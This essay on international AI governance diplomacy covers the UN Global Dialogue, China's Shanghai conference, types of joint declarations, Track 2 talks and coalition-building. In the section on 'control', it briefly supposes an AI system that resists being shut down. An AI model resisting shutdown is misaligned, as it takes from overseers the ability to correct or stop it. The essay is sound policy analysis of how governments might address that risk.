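The United States was the most important absence in Geneva. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, an American official, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and no other country joined him, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The Panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. Any agreement reached in Geneva without the United States would therefore have covered at most a quarter of that computing power.

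The United States prefers to work with allies. The Next Web (2026) reports that in June the G7 group of rich democracies had a framework for "trusted partners" and had not consulted developing countries on it. China took advantage of this by opening its own conference in Shanghai ten days after the Dialogue, with official representatives, business leaders and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement there to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

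The Shanghai chair's statement, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), goes further on extreme risk than the four areas from Geneva. It calls for measures to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", asks leading companies to develop AI prudently, and proposes global emergency response mechanisms. It also supports the UN's Dialogue and Panel. But China chose the wording, and attending the conference did not commit anyone to it.

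America and China were closer in some other settings. In May their presidents agreed to start official talks on AI. On 2 September, under America's G20 presidency, the group's innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about new technologies. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece, lists innovation policy and workforce development among the statement's subjects. The American government therefore seems less opposed to discussing AI with China than to doing so through the UN.

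### Four ways to speak together despite disagreement

Suppose 100 delegations discuss the sentence "Governments should require AI developers to prove that people can shut their systems down." Eighty want it, 15 don't mind, and five object. Even with these views fixed, the published result depends heavily on the kind of document the delegations choose.

| Document | Who approves the wording | What happens to the sentence |
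|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The chair | "Many delegations" supported it |
| Negotiated declaration | Everyone | The five get it weakened or removed |
| Joint statement by the willing | Those who sign | 80 delegations publish it in full |
| Declaration with reservations | Everyone, with exceptions on record | It stays, and five state that they don't accept it |

A chair's summary can be written quickly, and no delegation can block it. It can also report disagreement openly. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government, as chair, recorded that participants had "a range of views" on which risks to prioritise, which was more informative than a list of supposed agreements. But a summary commits nobody, and any government can later say that it never agreed with the chair's account. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance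 2026* (2026) recommended that the Dialogue work towards a global roadmap. Governments would have found that roadmap harder to disown if they had negotiated it.

A negotiated declaration carries more weight because each government has accepted the words. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both agreed to this wording, though in a small invited group and under an earlier American president. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text was unclear on global governance and did too little on national security. Weakening a text to keep reluctant governments can also lose those that wanted something stronger.

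A joint statement avoids this trade-off because only its supporters sign. In 2012, 16 countries issued one on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and by 2015 a later version had 159 supporters. The campaign led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed countries stayed out of both. The Elders' open letter did not bind the leaders it addressed.

Reservations let dissenters join a document while showing exactly where they disagree. The G20 leaders' declaration of 2017 recorded the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, alongside the other 19 members' statement that the agreement was "irreversible". The other members kept their wording, and the United States still joined the rest of the declaration. If many members enter reservations on many subjects, though, the document becomes a list of separate positions. Reservations also help little when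 the one dissenter is the country that matters most.

A mixed board would probably do best with a short common text and named reservations, because its members could then support the text without giving up their own causes. To negotiate, the members also have to tell their spokesperson in advance what to accept, what to refuse and what to bring back to them. For example, a board that wants AI companies to report serious accidents within 24 hours could let its spokesperson settle for 72 hours but not for a voluntary system. If the spokesperson has no such instructions, the other side may doubt that an agreement will last.

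### "Existential", "safety" or "development"

Diplomats can sometimes get agreement by changing a word. The term "existential risk" conveys the stakes, but it can sound remote to a government whose citizens lack electricity. "Safety" is easier to accept because it covers everything from harmful chatbots to human extinction. "Development" attracts the most countries, but a meeting on development can easily leave out extinction.

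The main AI summits no longer have "safety" in their names. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. At the French summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The change of name brought in more subjects and countries, but also made it easier to attend without discussing the worst risks.

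China increasingly talks about control of AI. In Shanghai, Xi warned of "loss of control", his first known use of the phrase about AI, according to the China specialist Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Forum*. She cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An American scientist and a Chinese official could therefore both support "human control of AI" when the scientist is worried about a system that resists being shut down and the official about a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. This ambiguity makes a declaration easier to agree on, but the disagreement is likely to return when somebody has to write the rules.

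Experiments provide some evidence against the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. In three experiments with 10,800 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. However, the participants were members of the public who read a few headlines, whereas a finance minister with a fixed budget may have to choose which of the two to address. A more useful test would show officials the same safety measure under each of the three labels and ask which version their government would sign.

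### Talking without a mandate

Governments sometimes learn what the other side would accept through talks between people who have no authority to negotiate. Diplomats call official talks Track 1. In Track 2, academics, retired officials and other private experts meet without speaking for their governments. In Track 1.5, serving officials join them but speak only for themselves. Participants in unofficial talks can try out an idea without committing anyone, and their governments can deny any connection with the idea if it goes badly.

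Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds and three studies of AI terminology. Studying terminology makes sense because the two sides use words like "control" differently. In May 2024 the Chinese and US governments held official talks on AI. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

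This order of events doesn't show that the unofficial talks caused the agreement. Xiao and colleagues also work for the centre that runs the Chinese side of the talks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that unofficial statements on AI risk have informed official negotiations, but such influence is hard to prove because much of it is private.

In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on nuclear danger, proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. In December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy. The scientists' technical proposal had reached both leaders, but it didn't settle the political dispute over inspections, so the governments' 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground.

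Youth groups and former leaders could do similar work, provided they bring something governments lack. A former leader may bring the trust of an old opponent. Young leaders would probably need technical knowledge or a proposal that neither side could risk making first.

### Everyone, or only those who matter most

The concentration of AI development is a strong argument for negotiating in small groups. An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90 per cent of the computing power that the Panel counted, and two governments can bargain in much more detail than 163. They can also share secrets about cyberattacks or dangerous biology that neither would reveal at a meeting of thousands.

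But being small isn't enough to make a coalition effective. The new organisation in Shanghai is fairly small and includes only one of the two leading AI powers. Small groups also leave out most of the people at risk. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. If the two powers agreed to accept a risk that both considered worthwhile, those countries could share the harm without having had a say.

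The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how a small group can become a universal one. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it at first, but every country eventually joined. It could take effect once it was ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's use of the harmful chemicals. Members then restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

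A similar bargain on AI would offer developing countries money and computing power in return for supporting safety rules. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries had already joined a UN network for building AI capacity and that the UN would soon propose a development fund, according to Caixin Global (2026). But the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals could switch to substitutes, while an AI company that accepts strict limits may expect to lose its lead. The countries that most want access also have little leverage over the United States and China, which have most of the computing power. A universal forum can design such a bargain and make it fairer, but the bargain will probably have to wait until Washington and Beijing agree on the safety rules.

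The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should show whether the UN can move beyond collecting statements. Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will provide the co-chairs, and the Panel will have had much longer than three months to prepare its next report. An American delegation that took part in the discussion would be a big change, even if it disagreed with everyone. It would also be progress if the co-chairs recorded who disagreed about what, or if governments answered the civil society requests they passed over in Geneva. Governments that worry about losing control of AI can raise the issue without waiting for the co-chairs. If 50 of them made a joint statement in New York, other governments could see how much support the issue has and decide whether to join.
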